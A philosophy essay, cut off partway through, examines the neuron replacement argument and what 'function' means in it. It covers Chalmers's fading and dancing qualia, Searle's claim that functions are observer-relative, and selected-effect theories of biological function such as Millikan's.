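# Do Neurons Have Functions of Their Own? The Neuron Replacement Argument and Its Presuppositions

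## What does the neuron replacement argument assume about a neuron's function?

The neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces a single neuron in a living person's brain with an artificial part, usually a silicon chip, that has the same function. The person goes on talking and acting as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until no biological neurons remain. Defenders of the argument conclude that the person still has a mind and, in stronger versions, has the same conscious experiences as at the start. If they are right, a mind does not depend on biological material as such.

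A neuron is a cell specialized for signaling. Other cells release chemicals onto it, and these change the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron sends an electrical pulse down a long fiber and releases chemicals onto other cells at the fiber's end. The artificial part has to receive and send these signals without changing how the neighboring cells react.

Much of the dispute concerns the argument's last step, from sameness of function to sameness of experience. Two objections challenge earlier steps. According to the assignment objection, a neuron has no function until an observer assigns it one, so "same function" does not describe a fact about the brain. According to the difference objection, an artificial part always behaves differently from a neuron in some respect, so it cannot preserve the process that matters. The strength of each objection depends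 on what "function" means, and the writers who developed the argument used the word in several senses.

### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever material carries out that role. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress, a wish for it to stop, and wincing. The distress and the wish are themselves mental states, whereas behaviorism defines the mind by sensory inputs and dispositions to act. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists identify mental states partly by their causal relations to other mental states, so a creature could meet the behaviorist's conditions for having a mind but fail the functionalist's. The replacement argument concerns parts inside the head as well as outward behavior because, for a functionalist, what happens between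 stimulus and response matters.

Functionalism rose to prominence in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, its supporters' favorite argument was multiple realizability, the thesis that physically very different systems can have the same mental state. Functionalists therefore accused those who identify mental states with brain states of "chauvinism", which Block's *The China Brain* describes as denying mental properties to systems that have them.

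### Pylyshyn's chips and Cuda's homunculi

The replacement scenario entered this debate as an argument against the American philosopher John Searle. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle imagines sitting in a room and following a program for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside take his replies for those of a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that a machine would also need causal powers equivalent to those of a brain.

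Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, replied in a commentary that the journal printed alongside the article. He imagined integrated circuit chips gradually replacing your brain cells, each programmed to keep "the input-output function of each unit identical" to that of the cell it replaced. On Searle's view, you would in all likelihood keep speaking exactly as you do now but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn found this astonishing and offered it as a reason to reject the view. His example was about meaning, or intentionality (the capacity of a thought or word to be about something), and not about conscious experience.

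Searle's reply was milder than accounts of the debate usually suggest. He wrote that whether chips could have intentionality was an empirical question, and he offered no proof in advance that they could not. Doctors repairing a damaged brain might, he allowed, find a way to reproduce the electrochemical basis of thought in silicon. He denied only that having the right program guarantees intentionality. In the same exchange, John Haugeland had imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a coating that stops them from firing, while a demon stimulates each one as if its neighbors had fired. Searle accepted that she would understand Chinese, because a demon that reproduces the right causes, rather than merely describing them, also produces their effects. So in 1980 Searle already allowed that an outside agent could do part of a neuron's work, though he and Pylyshyn disagreed about how to specify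 that work.

Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, aimed a more elaborate version of the argument at physicalists who, like Searle, tie the mind to the brain's own causal powers. Cuda replaced the chips with homunculi, tiny people who each take over one neuron's "functional role". (Block had already used robots with homunculi in their heads for the opposite purpose, to argue against functionalists.) The patient, Fred, has a long series of operations, with days of ordinary life between them. After about a trillion operations, none of his brain's original matter remains. Most of the homunculi no longer touch any neurons and instead call out to one another the states that the missing neurons would have been in. Only those at the edges still read and adjust the nerve cells that connect Fred's "brain" to the rest of him. Cuda describes the homunculi as doing the neurons' jobs, although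 shouting has almost nothing physical in common with releasing a neurotransmitter.

### Chalmers's definitions

The version that most later discussion takes up comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. It concerns experience, and it replaces loose talk of roles with a definition. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a functional organization as an abstract pattern of causal interaction. To specify one, a theorist has to give:

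1. a number of components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. a system of dependency relations, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs to the system, and how the system's outputs depend on previous states.

In symbols, if time runs in steps, sᵢ(t) is the state of component i at time t, and x(t) is the input, then each of the n components has a rule fᵢ such that

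sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)),

with a further rule for the outputs. The definition leaves the nature of the components and their states open.

For example, a simple system might have two components, A and B, each either quiet or active. A is active at the next step if there is an input now. B is active at the next step if A is active now and B is not. The system gives an output whenever B is active, so under a steady input it settles into one pulse every second step. Two cells, two electrical relays or two clerks with flags could all behave this way.

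On this account, a physical system realizes an organization when it divides into the right number of physical parts, each with the right number of states, and the causal dependencies among the parts match those in the specification. Since a system divides into parts in many ways, it has many organizations, at different grains. Chalmers notes that even the two hemispheres of a brain probably realize some simple two-component organization. He requires the relevant grain to be fine enough to determine the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser level might be too.

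Two systems are functional duplicates (Chalmers's term is "functional isomorphs") if they share an organization at such a grain and are in corresponding states. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin might share your organization but would not share your experiences. Under Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, any functional duplicate of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality. He offers it as a claim about what the laws of nature allow, and grants that a duplicate without experience is at least conceivable.

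### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers argues for the principle by reductio, assuming the opposite and deriving something hard to believe. He supposes that a silicon system, Robot, has the same functional organization as a conscious person but no experience. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", so Robot would be a case of absent qualia. Chalmers then builds a series of cases between the person and Robot.

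In the first case, a single chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. In the second case, a chip also replaces a neighboring neuron. A standard digital link joins the two chips directly, so the converters between them are no longer needed. The silicon region grows in the same way, with biochemical machinery remaining only at its border, until the whole brain is silicon. Functional organization and behavioral dispositions stay constant throughout.

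If experience is present at one end of the series of replacements and absent at the other, it must disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

If experience disappears all at once, replacing one neuron can eliminate an entire field of experience, and putting the neuron back can restore it. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. It would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any that physics has found, and the threshold, whether half the brain had been replaced or a quarter, would be arbitrary. One could even replace the critical neuron's parts step by step, until replacing a few molecules made the difference. Chalmers thinks systems in which small causes have large effects are different, because their fundamental laws are still continuous and the systems pass through intermediate values.

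Suppose instead that experience fades. Midway along the series is Joe, who is watching a basketball game. He praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and a throbbing headache, exactly as the original person would. But by hypothesis he experiences something like tepid pink, a distant rumble and the mildest twinge. Joe is conscious and rational, but he is mistaken about nearly everything he experiences. This differs from ordinary fading, such as dropping off to sleep, in which a person loses discrimination and responsiveness along with experience. It also differs from the case of people who deny their own blindness, because their capacity to form beliefs is impaired.

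Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might know that his experience is fading but be unable to say so, screaming inwardly while his mouth says "I see a red object". Chalmers replies that nothing in the system's processing could correspond to this new belief or to the horror, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips reproduce what the missing neurons would have done. He concludes that the most reasonable hypothesis is that experience does not fade at all, in which case Robot was conscious from the beginning.

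This argument differs from the simple induction that critics sometimes take it to be. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, set out the induction in three steps: replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference; the surgeon repeats the step until no neurons are left; therefore the final brain is conscious. That argument has the same form as the puzzle about removing grains from a heap, and it would be weak for the same reason. Chalmers allows that experience might vary along a continuum, and his argument rests instead on the implausibility of Joe.

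Joe's case does not address the worry that a silicon duplicate might see blue where the original sees red, because someone whose colors had partly shifted would not be wrong about how many distinctions they experience or how vivid they are. Chalmers addresses this worry with a second thought experiment, "dancing qualia". He imagines the brain at successive stages of replacement, such as ten percent and twenty percent. If the ends of the series differ as much as red and blue, some two neighboring stages must differ noticeably. He then imagines installing the silicon circuit that separates those two stages in the person's head, as a backup beside the neural circuit, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth makes an apple look red, then blue, then red again to the person. Yet the functional organization is the same as it would have been without the flip, so the person does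 not start, exclaim or judge that anything has changed. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, because the change is sudden and happens under full attention. The same thought experiment can be used to argue against absent qualia, with experience switching between vivid and tepid.

He does not claim to have proved his conclusion, which is only that functional organization suffices for experience given the actual laws of nature. The argument does not rule out some possibilities, such as very slight inversions of experience and duplicates that run much faster or slower than the original.

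### Where the word "function" does its work

Everything above depends on the surgeon's keeping functional organization constant, and three remarks in Chalmers's paper have to secure this.

He first stipulates that the chip "performs precisely the same local function as the neuron". "Local" means that the chip only has to match what the neuron does at its own place in the network. The phrase does not specify which of the neuron's many effects, such as giving off heat, taking up space and using oxygen, belong to its function.

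A little later he says that the organization of the system will not change as long as the chip has "the right input/output function". Pylyshyn had used almost the same words. This function has to take account of history as well as present input, since a neuron that has just fired responds less readily than a rested one. Even then, it fits only the first stage of the replacement. Once two neighboring chips exchange digital signals, neither delivers any neurotransmitter to the other, so a rule that mentions neurotransmitters no longer describes the connection between them. The interior chips share with the neurons they replaced a place in a pattern of dependencies. The replacement series thus begins by preserving a physical input-output rule and ends by preserving the abstract organization given in the definition. The original chemistry still has to be reproduced only at the border of the silicon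 region.

The third remark concerns glial cells, the brain's other main family of cells. Chalmers sets aside whether they play a non-trivial role, but adds that if they do, they will count as components of the organization and the surgeon will replace them too. In effect, anything that makes a relevant difference counts as a part. More recent writers apply the same rule elsewhere. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) extends it to continuous dynamics and electromagnetic fields, which a comparison of two systems must include if consciousness depends on them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the complaint that philosophers and scientists focus too much on the neuron's electrical pulses, and suggests that it can be read as a constraint on which algorithms might realize consciousness rather than as an objection to digital consciousness.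 The rule makes the argument hard to refute by pointing to a neglected part of the brain. It also means that "neuron replacement" is shorthand, and that nobody knows in advance how much else the surgeon would have to replace.

### Four things a neuron's "function" can mean

Some cells in the visual cortex fire when a vertical edge appears at a particular spot in the visual field. Someone who asks what such a cell's function is may want any of four answers.

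In one sense, a neuron's function is what it is for, as opposed to everything it happens to do. This is called its proper function. A neuron that responds to edges, for example, is presumably for signaling them. If injury silences it, it still has that function but fails to perform it. Biologists and philosophers have competing theories of where such purposes come from.

Another kind of function is the causal-role function, the contribution a neuron makes to some capacity of the system that contains it. For example, a neuron that helps the brain pick out the outlines of objects also contributes to the pattern of blood flow that a brain scanner records, so its causal-role function depends on which capacity someone wants to explain.

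A neuron's input-output function is the rule that links what arrives at the cell to what the cell sends out. The rule covers good and bad performance alike, so it includes any runaway bursts the cell fires during an epileptic seizure as well as its responses to visual edges.

Last, the cell has a place in a functional organization. A description of this place specifies how many possible states one component among billions has, and how its state changes depending on the states of the others. The description doesn't mention edges, pulses or chemicals, and one of Cuda's homunculi could occupy the same place.

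During a seizure, what a neuron does can differ from its purpose. A surgeon could preserve the cell's purpose with a chip that signals edges and never takes part in a seizure, but the patient's behavior would change. Chalmers's instructions require the chip to reproduce the runaway bursts too, because without them the new system would not be a duplicate.

### The two objections, premise by premise

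The assignment objection to the replacement argument comes from Searle's 1980 reply to his commentators, where he writes that "functional attributions are always observer relative". Something is observer-relative if it exists only in relation to observers' attitudes or interests. For example, a banknote is money only because people treat it as money.

1. The replacement argument infers that the mind survives from the premise that each new part has the same function as the neuron it replaces.
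2. Nothing has a function until an observer assigns one to it.
3. So "this chip has the same function as that neuron" reports an assignment and names no fact about the brain itself.
4. Whether a person has a mind, and what that person experiences, does not depend on what observers assign to the person's neurons.
5. So sameness of function gives no ground for concluding that the mind survives, and the replacement argument fails.

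The reasoning holds only if "function" has the same sense in premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 is most plausible if "function" means a purpose. It looks much less plausible if "function" means an input-output rule, since a certain dose of neurotransmitter makes a cell fire whether or not anyone takes an interest. A defender of the objection can answer that someone still has to decide which of the cell's effects count as outputs and how finely to divide its states. The objection depends on whether that decision creates the input-output pattern or picks out one that was already there.

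The difference objection accepts that there are facts about what neurons do, and denies that silicon can match them.

1. The mind depends on some process in the brain, and a replacement preserves the mind only if it preserves that process.
2. An artificial part always behaves differently from a neuron in some respect.
3. A part that behaves differently from a neuron in some respect cannot preserve the process.
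4. So no artificial part preserves the process.
5. So replacing neurons with artificial parts does not preserve the mind.

Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, takes a similar position. He writes that the idea of such neurons was once a major reason he cared about digital consciousness, but that it fails under closer scrutiny. Bekkers and Ciaunica object on other grounds. They grant that a chip could copy a neuron's functional role perfectly, but deny that experience would come with it.

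Premise 2 is easy to accept, because almost any difference will do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* points out that a silicon duplicate of a human in an oxygen-rich environment would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand. The argument depends mainly on Premise 3, which is too strong as it stands. Chalmers observes that the molecular details of living neurons change from moment to moment, and nobody supposes that these changes make the brain keep losing the process its mind depends on. The objector therefore has to say which differences matter. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* likewise says that anyone who ties consciousness to a substrate must identify the substrate's causal role that is relevant to consciousness, and then ask whether another medium could fill it.

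Even a successful difference objection would not refute the principle of organizational invariance. Chalmers replies that if silicon could not perform a neuron's local function, no silicon system would be a functional duplicate of a brain, and the principle applies only to functional duplicates. But the principle would lose its best-known example, and we could not draw any conclusions about silicon minds from the replacement argument.

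A critic can also combine the objections into a dilemma. If a neuron's function is its purpose, observers assign it, but if its function is everything the neuron does, no artificial part ever has the same function. A defender of the replacement argument therefore needs a third sense of "function", such as a pattern of causes and effects that exists without observers and that a part made of something else could share.

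## Do functions exist only because observers assign them?

Searle claimed in 1980 that functional attributions are always observer-relative, and he defended this claim fully in two books in the 1990s. Both rely on a distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative features, which Searle (1995) explains in *The Construction of Social Reality* using the example of a screwdriver. Its mass and its composition of wood and metal are intrinsic because it would have them whatever anyone thought of it. But it is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one, so that feature is observer-relative. As a rough test, he suggests asking whether a feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. He makes an exception for mental states, which would fail the test but which he counts as intrinsic because a person can think about a screwdriver without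 anyone else regarding them as doing so.

People can be mistaken about observer-relative features. Someone who denies that the object is a screwdriver is wrong, just like someone who misstates its weight. So according to the assignment objection, neuroscientists can be right or wrong about a neuron's function, but people's attitudes and interests are part of what makes a correct statement of that function correct.

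### The heart that thumps

Searle considers it an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, and that pumping blood helps keep an animal alive. When we say that the function of the heart is to pump blood, he argues, we add a value to these facts, because we assume that survival is good. His evidence is that once the heart has a function, we can speak of malfunction, heart disease, and better and worse hearts. We don't speak of better and worse stones unless we want to use them for something, such as a paperweight.

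He then supposes that people had different values. If they thought that the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be better. If they valued death above all, a function of cancer would be to hasten it. The causal facts would not change. Searle had already imagined, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), people who cared only about the heart's thumping, or about its gravitational pull on the moon. He concluded that "in addition to its various causal relations, the heart does not have any functions."

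Searle applies the point to neurons in the same book. If you shake your head while reading, your eyes turn the opposite way, which keeps the image on the retina steady. Fluid moving in the inner ear triggers neuron firings that pass through the brain stem and cerebellum to the eye muscles. Neuroscientists say that the function of this reflex is to stabilize the retinal image. Searle accepts that description but denies that the reflex has any such aim. In his view, it is a mechanism with an effect, and the effect counts as a success only by the standards of people who value good vision.

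Searle also gives an argument from language, which he calls "perhaps decisive". The function of oars is rowing, and to row is to push against water with a lever that turns on a fixed point. Yet he denies that pushing against water in this way is the function of oars. He thinks statements about causes stay true when we swap one description of a thing for another. Because statements about functions don't, he infers that they depend on how some mind looks at the thing.

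An objector can use Searle's account of observer-relative features to accuse functionalism of circularity. On that account, such features always come from the mental states of observers. If a neuron has a function only because a mind assigns it one, minds must exist before any neuron has a function. A mind therefore can't consist of functions, because there would be none until a mind existed. I think this is the strongest form of the objection.

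Some philosophers of neuroscience agree with Searle. Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, calls functional description "ineliminably perspectival" because it relies in the end on an observer's decisions about what matters in the system. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* illustrates this dependence with historical views of the heart. The ancient physician Galen thought that the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste, so he took its central wall for a porous filter. William Harvey thought of the heart as a pump, which allowed him to identify what its muscles do. Without some idea of what the heart is for, an anatomist could not say why the muscles belong to the mechanism and the heart's color does not.

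### The stone knife and the hummingbird's beak

Gordon Swobe opened a debate with a plain version of the objection in February 2025 on The Important Questions, an online discussion list. In *functions are assigned, not intrinsic* (Swobe, 2025), he describes a walker on a mountain path who notices a flat, sharp-edged stone about the size of a hand. It looks like a random chip off a boulder, but it could serve as a knife. Swobe says the stone has no function of its own and the walker gives it one. He thinks that observers assign all functions in this way, and that functionalism is therefore at best a useful fiction.

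Jason Resch, a functionalist, replied that Swobe was using "function" in a different sense. A knife's function is its purpose, whereas functionalists mean something closer to a function in mathematics, in which an input fixes an output. Swobe answered that minds assign mathematical functions too, and pointed to the word "assigned" in the dictionary definition that Resch had quoted. This reply is weak because "assigned" there means only that each element of one set corresponds to an element of another, and things can correspond without anyone pairing them up. For example, the length of a metal rod would depend on its temperature even in a world without thermometers.

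Resch also asked why a process should need an observer if an atom does not. Fusion goes on in the sun whether or not anyone ascribes "fusionness" to it. Swobe held that mountains, and computers as physical structures, exist without observers, but that computations do not. By that division, fusion surely exists without observers, and it is hard to see why a neuron's firing would not.

Terren Suydam instead argued that even purposes can exist without observers. A hummingbird's long beak lets it reach nectar deep inside a flower, and this contributes to the bird's fitness whether or not a theorist describes it. Suydam said that we discover such functions. Swobe replied that we discover the beak and its activity, and then assign the beak a function because we value the lives of hummingbirds. Suydam answered that the bird's survival depends on its beak whatever anyone thinks of hummingbirds, and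 that if anything assigns the function, evolution does. Swobe called this anthropomorphism, since evolution is a blind process with no purpose. Suydam agreed that evolution has no purpose, but maintained that without the beak's function there would be no bird for anyone to value.

I think Suydam and Swobe were each right about something. We can't infer what a beak is supposed to do just from the fact that hummingbirds with short beaks starve. We also need either a premise that starving is bad or a theory that derives a part's purpose from its history of selection. But we don't assign the bird's dependence on its beak. When Suydam proposed calling a property intrinsic if the bird could not survive without it, Swobe answered that Suydam was making that assignment too. This answer confuses the choice of a word with the fact it describes, since a hummingbird with a broken beak starves whatever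 words we use.

Swobe's "we" raises another problem for him. Searle says that nature contains no functions "except for those parts of nature that are conscious", and that some animals besides humans can impose functions on things. If hummingbirds are conscious and want nectar, their own wants supply a value, and a beak could have a function on a planet without people. That function would still be relative to a mind, which is consistent with Searle's thesis, but the mind need not belong to an onlooker. Likewise, the patient in the replacement argument has a stake in what their own neurons do, whatever the surgeon values.

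### From values to causes

In *Real Algorithms*, Bolender takes Searle to be saying that "the function of the heart is to pump blood" combines two claims, that the heart makes blood circulate and that it is good for blood to circulate. Only the second depends on anyone's values, and the first is still true without it. Bolender accepts that everyday talk of functions is normative, but proposes that scientists replace the everyday concept with a purely descriptive one. He compares the old concept to that of up and down, which has no place in modern descriptions of the universe.

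So even if talk about functions involves norms, it doesn't follow that the causal facts are observer-relative. Searle never says that it follows, and his own examples count against that inference. Earthquakes are bad for real estate values only because people buy and sell land, but the ground would shake even if nobody did.

To defeat the replacement argument, then, the objector has to show that the surgeon relies on the value as well as the cause. It is hard to find the value in the surgeon's instructions, which require only that the chip respond to incoming signals as the neuron did and affect the neighboring cells in the same way. If people prized neurons for their warmth, as Searle's worshippers prize hearts for their noise, their surgeons would regard a tiny heater as a perfect replacement for a neuron. But the neighboring cells would stop receiving the neuron's signals, and after enough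 operations the patient would stop talking. These people can decide which effect of a neuron to call its function, but not which effects keep the patient talking.

Searle distinguishes functions that we give things by using them, as with screwdrivers, from functions that we ascribe to natural processes when explaining how organisms survive. He says that in an artificial heart the first kind replaces the second. By the same classification, a neuron and the chip that replaces it would have different kinds of function. But a patient with an artificial heart stays alive because it moves blood, as a natural heart does.

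The objector can correctly reply that someone still has to choose which of a neuron's countless effects to copy, as the thumping example shows. But in the replacement argument, the effects to copy are those that have to stay the same for the rest of the brain, and the patient's behavior, to carry on as before. People look for these effects because they are interested in minds, but their interest doesn't determine which effects these are. Searle allows the same for the heart when he says that, given that we value survival, we can discover that its function is to pump blood.

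The choice may extend beyond effects to the levels into which a mechanism divides. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that anyone who thinks functions depend on an explanatory perspective must say the same about these levels. Its example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons influence one another through electric fields instead of synapses. The mechanism for ephaptic coupling cuts across the levels of the mechanism for synaptic firing. If the paper is right, there may be no single correct way to divide a brain into components, and an objector could say that the replacement argument only seems to be about the brain because neurons look like obvious units.

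I don't think this rescues the objection, because a description can depend on our choices even when the thing it describes does not. In *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, White uses the example of an ice cube to reply to Searle's related claim that computation is observer-relative. Physicists choose which large-scale quantities, such as temperature, to use in describing the ice, and that choice determines how they group its microscopic states, but whether the ice melts does not depend on their choice.

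White's answer also applies to the argument about oars. Many true statements depend on how we describe a thing. Aristotle observed that a doctor who builds a house does so as a housebuilder and not as a doctor, and nobody concludes from this that building a house depends on an observer. White grants that such statements need a privileged set of concepts, but denies that they therefore need an observer.

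The word "intrinsic" causes part of the trouble. White quotes the philosopher Endicott's complaint that Searle uses it in several senses: for what lower-level properties determine, for what we can define in physical terms, and, most often, for what is real. Something can be intrinsic in one of these senses but not in another. "Pump" is hardly a term of fundamental physics, yet Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, says that hearts "intrinsically pump blood" and that this is not a convention of ours. A neuron's pattern of responses could be real in the same way.

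### The appeal to Hume

Swobe anticipates this reply in his opening message, where he imagines a functionalist who concedes that minds assign functions but says that some functions point to objective causal structures in the brain. He answers that David Hume showed that intelligent minds assign those structures too, so they are "functions by another name".

Hume argued that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see one motion follow another but never see a power that makes the second happen. He thought our idea of a necessary connection comes from the habit of expecting the second after the first. This argument isn't enough to support Swobe's position, because Hume also defined a cause as an object followed by another, where objects similar to the first are always followed by objects similar to the second, and such regularities can hold without a mind. Someone who accepts the regularities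 but rejects hidden powers can still say that a certain type of cell fires whenever it receives a certain dose of neurotransmitter. Chalmers's definition of functional organization also requires claims about what a cell would do in circumstances that never arise. Philosophers disagree about whether regularities are enough to support such claims, but that dispute concerns all of science.

If minds really do assign all causal structure, the argument undermines the neuron's chemistry as well as its functions. Chemists call a molecule a neurotransmitter partly because of its effects on other cells, and an enzyme because it speeds up a reaction. Physicists know electric charge by how charged things affect one another. Resch asked why any of this should be a problem for functionalism and not for other theories of consciousness. Swobe answered that theories grounded in intrinsic properties, by which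 he meant physical and chemical properties, are immune. His example was identity theory, which holds that mental states are brain states. But if causal structure is a useful fiction, so is most of what chemists say about the brain.

An identity theorist could go further and say that if pain simply is a certain brain state, nothing has to cause it, and perhaps what matters is what that state is in itself, apart from anything it does. This position is coherent, but it gives up the evidence for placing the mind in the brain at all. We think experience depends on neurons because anesthetics acting on the brain remove it and damage to the visual cortex causes blindness. Without these causal claims, we would have no more reason to identify pain with a state of the neurons than with a state of the skull.

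The appeal to Hume also undermines the rest of the objection. In his exchange with Suydam, Swobe said that we discover the beak's activity and then assign its function, but we can't draw that contrast if minds assign the activity as well. Bolender traces Searle's argument to a different part of Hume, the division between facts and values, in which the mind adds value to a world that contains none. That argument needs plain facts for the mind to add value to, and in the case of the heart those facts are causal. Searle accepts causal facts as intrinsic, and includes "The moon causes the tides" in his list of intrinsic facts.

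### What Searle can consistently say

Searle can therefore hold without contradiction that purposes are observer-relative and that the brain's causal powers are not. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he says that none of the neurobiological processes relevant to vision is observer-relative, and that their specific physiology "matters desperately". If those powers are intrinsic, so is a neuron's power to make its neighbors fire. The assignment objection then does not apply to a replacement argument stated only in terms of such powers.

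Searle's own version of the replacement scenario confirms this. Doctors put silicon chips into the visual cortex of a patient who is going blind, and keep adding chips as the brain deteriorates. Searle describes three possible outcomes. In the first, mental life continues unchanged. In the second, consciousness shrinks to nothing while behavior stays the same. In the third, the mind survives in a paralyzed body. He says that in the second case the chips duplicate certain input-output functions of the brain but lack its power to cause consciousness. This is possible only if there is a fact about whether the chips duplicate those functions.

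He also resists the argument for different reasons. He thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, and adds that this is an empirical claim nobody could establish in advance. This is a form of the difference objection. He further holds that functional role is irrelevant to whether conscious states exist, which would count against functionalism even if every function were as intrinsic as mass.

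Searle himself relies on sameness of causal role. He is certain that his dog is conscious, partly because of its behavior and partly because its eyes, ears and skin play a causal role in its experiences that is relevantly like that of his own. He notes that calling something an eye or an ear already attributes a function to it. If that attribution only expressed his values, he could learn nothing about the dog from it.

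It is less clear how much sameness Searle can accept across different materials. In his 1990 address, he allows that carburetors can be made of brass or steel, because a carburetor is defined by the physical effect it produces, but he says nobody claims that one could be made of pigeons. A chip that replaces a single neuron, taking in and releasing the right chemicals at the right times, resembles the steel carburetor. Chips deep inside a silicon region are closer to the pigeons, because they keep the neurons' pattern of dependencies but few of their physical effects. Searle accepts that we can discover patterns in the brain, and that we could require the right causal connections among their parts. He denies that finding such a pattern would explain a visual experience. If the assignment objection has any force once purposes are set aside, it lies in this doubt about whether an abstract pattern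 of causes belongs to the brain in the way that pumping belongs to the heart.

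## Can biology fix a neuron's function without an observer?

Suydam told Swobe that evolution, if anything, assigns the hummingbird's beak its function. Philosophers of biology have been developing this view since the 1970s. Many of them think that a part's purpose depends on its history, while others think it depends on how the organism keeps itself alive. Either way, the part would have its purpose even if nobody had ever studied the animal. If one of these theories is right, the assignment objection fails even for purposes, where it looked most plausible. But the replacement argument also needs a function that a neuron and a chip can share, and preserving that function must keep the patient's mind going.

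A cell in the frog's eye is a better test here than the heart, the usual example in this debate, because it is a neuron and because the scientists who made it famous had two names for it.

### The frog's bug detector

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded electrical pulses from single fibers in the optic nerves of leopard frogs. Each fiber is the outgoing branch of a cell in the retina. Earlier researchers had tested such cells mainly with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to test them with things a frog would eat or flee from, so they used a magnet to slide small objects over the inside of an aluminum hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. Nearly all the fibers fell into four groups, which responded to sharp edges, to the curved outlines of small dark objects, to moving edges, and to dimming. The brightness of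 the lighting made little difference.

The experimenters found the fibers that respond to small dark objects the most remarkable. Such a fiber fires when an object up to about three degrees wide enters its patch of the visual field, and it keeps firing if the object stops there. A straight edge has no effect. The fiber stayed silent when the experimenters moved in a large dark square side first, but it fired well when they moved the square in corner first. They then waved a color photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye and got no response. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the response was excellent. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared.

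Lettvin and colleagues named these fibers "net convexity detectors" but admitted that they were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". The first name describes a shape and the second describes prey, and in the pond the two usually, but not always, occur together. They also report that a frog will leap at any moving object the size of an insect or worm, and will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

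### Functions from a history of selection

The modern debate starts from a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with reorienting the subject. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, quote Wright's formula, on which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. The formula fits hearts, but it also counts some effects that are not functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a break in a gas hose and passes out from the fumes before mending it. The break is still there because it releases gas, so the formula wrongly makes releasing gas its function.

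Selected-effect theories repair the formula by saying what kind of "because" it needs. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, identifies a trait's proper function with the effect for which natural selection favored it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a broader definition that also covers words, customs and tools. Leaving out her refinements, an item has the proper function F if it meets either of two conditions:

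1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
2. Something that has F as its own function produced the item as its normal means of bringing F about.

Millikan calls a function "derived" when an item gets it from its producer.

The frog's cell gets its function from the cells it was copied from. Similar cells in earlier frogs fired when insects came near, which helped those frogs catch some of the insects and leave more offspring. The offspring inherited the genes for building such cells. The cell in today's frog exists partly because of those meals, and its function is to do whatever its predecessors did that helped frogs survive and reproduce.

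Theorists differ over how much selection this requires. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes a strong version, in which selection must have favored the trait, from a weak one, in which the trait need only have helped ancestors survive and reproduce. If all frogs had always had the cell, selection could not have favored frogs with it over frogs without it, so only the weak version would give the cell a function.

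Neither version depends on an observer's interests. Whether earlier frogs ate better because of these cells is a question about the past, and biologists could get the answer wrong. Critics argue that "function" can't mean a selected effect, because William Harvey knew the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. Millikan replies that her definition is a theory of what functions are, not a description of what speakers have in mind. Similarly, "water is H₂O" is a theory of what people were drinking long before chemistry existed. Searle would repeat that survival is a value we supply, but in the definition survival is only a cause of there being more such cells.

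The theory's main attraction is that it allows a thing to have a function it can't perform. A can opener that can't open any can is still a can opener. Millikan distinguishes being defective from being a borderline case. A monograph, for example, may be a borderline book, but it isn't a defective one. If a toxin silences one of the frog's bug detectors, nothing the cell now does identifies it as a bug detector, but because of its history it is still one that has stopped working. Success doesn't have to be common either. Mating displays have the function of attracting mates even if most of them fail.

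*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) had argued that appeals to selection rest on a misreading of the theory of evolution. Many freshwater protozoa have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that pumps out the water that constantly seeps in. Some marine protozoa have one too, although they tend to lose water instead. Cummins thinks the vacuole is almost certainly there for the same reason in both, so what it does cannot be the reason. An organism builds whatever its genetic plan specifies, and selection can only remove organisms whose plans work badly, not change the plans themselves.

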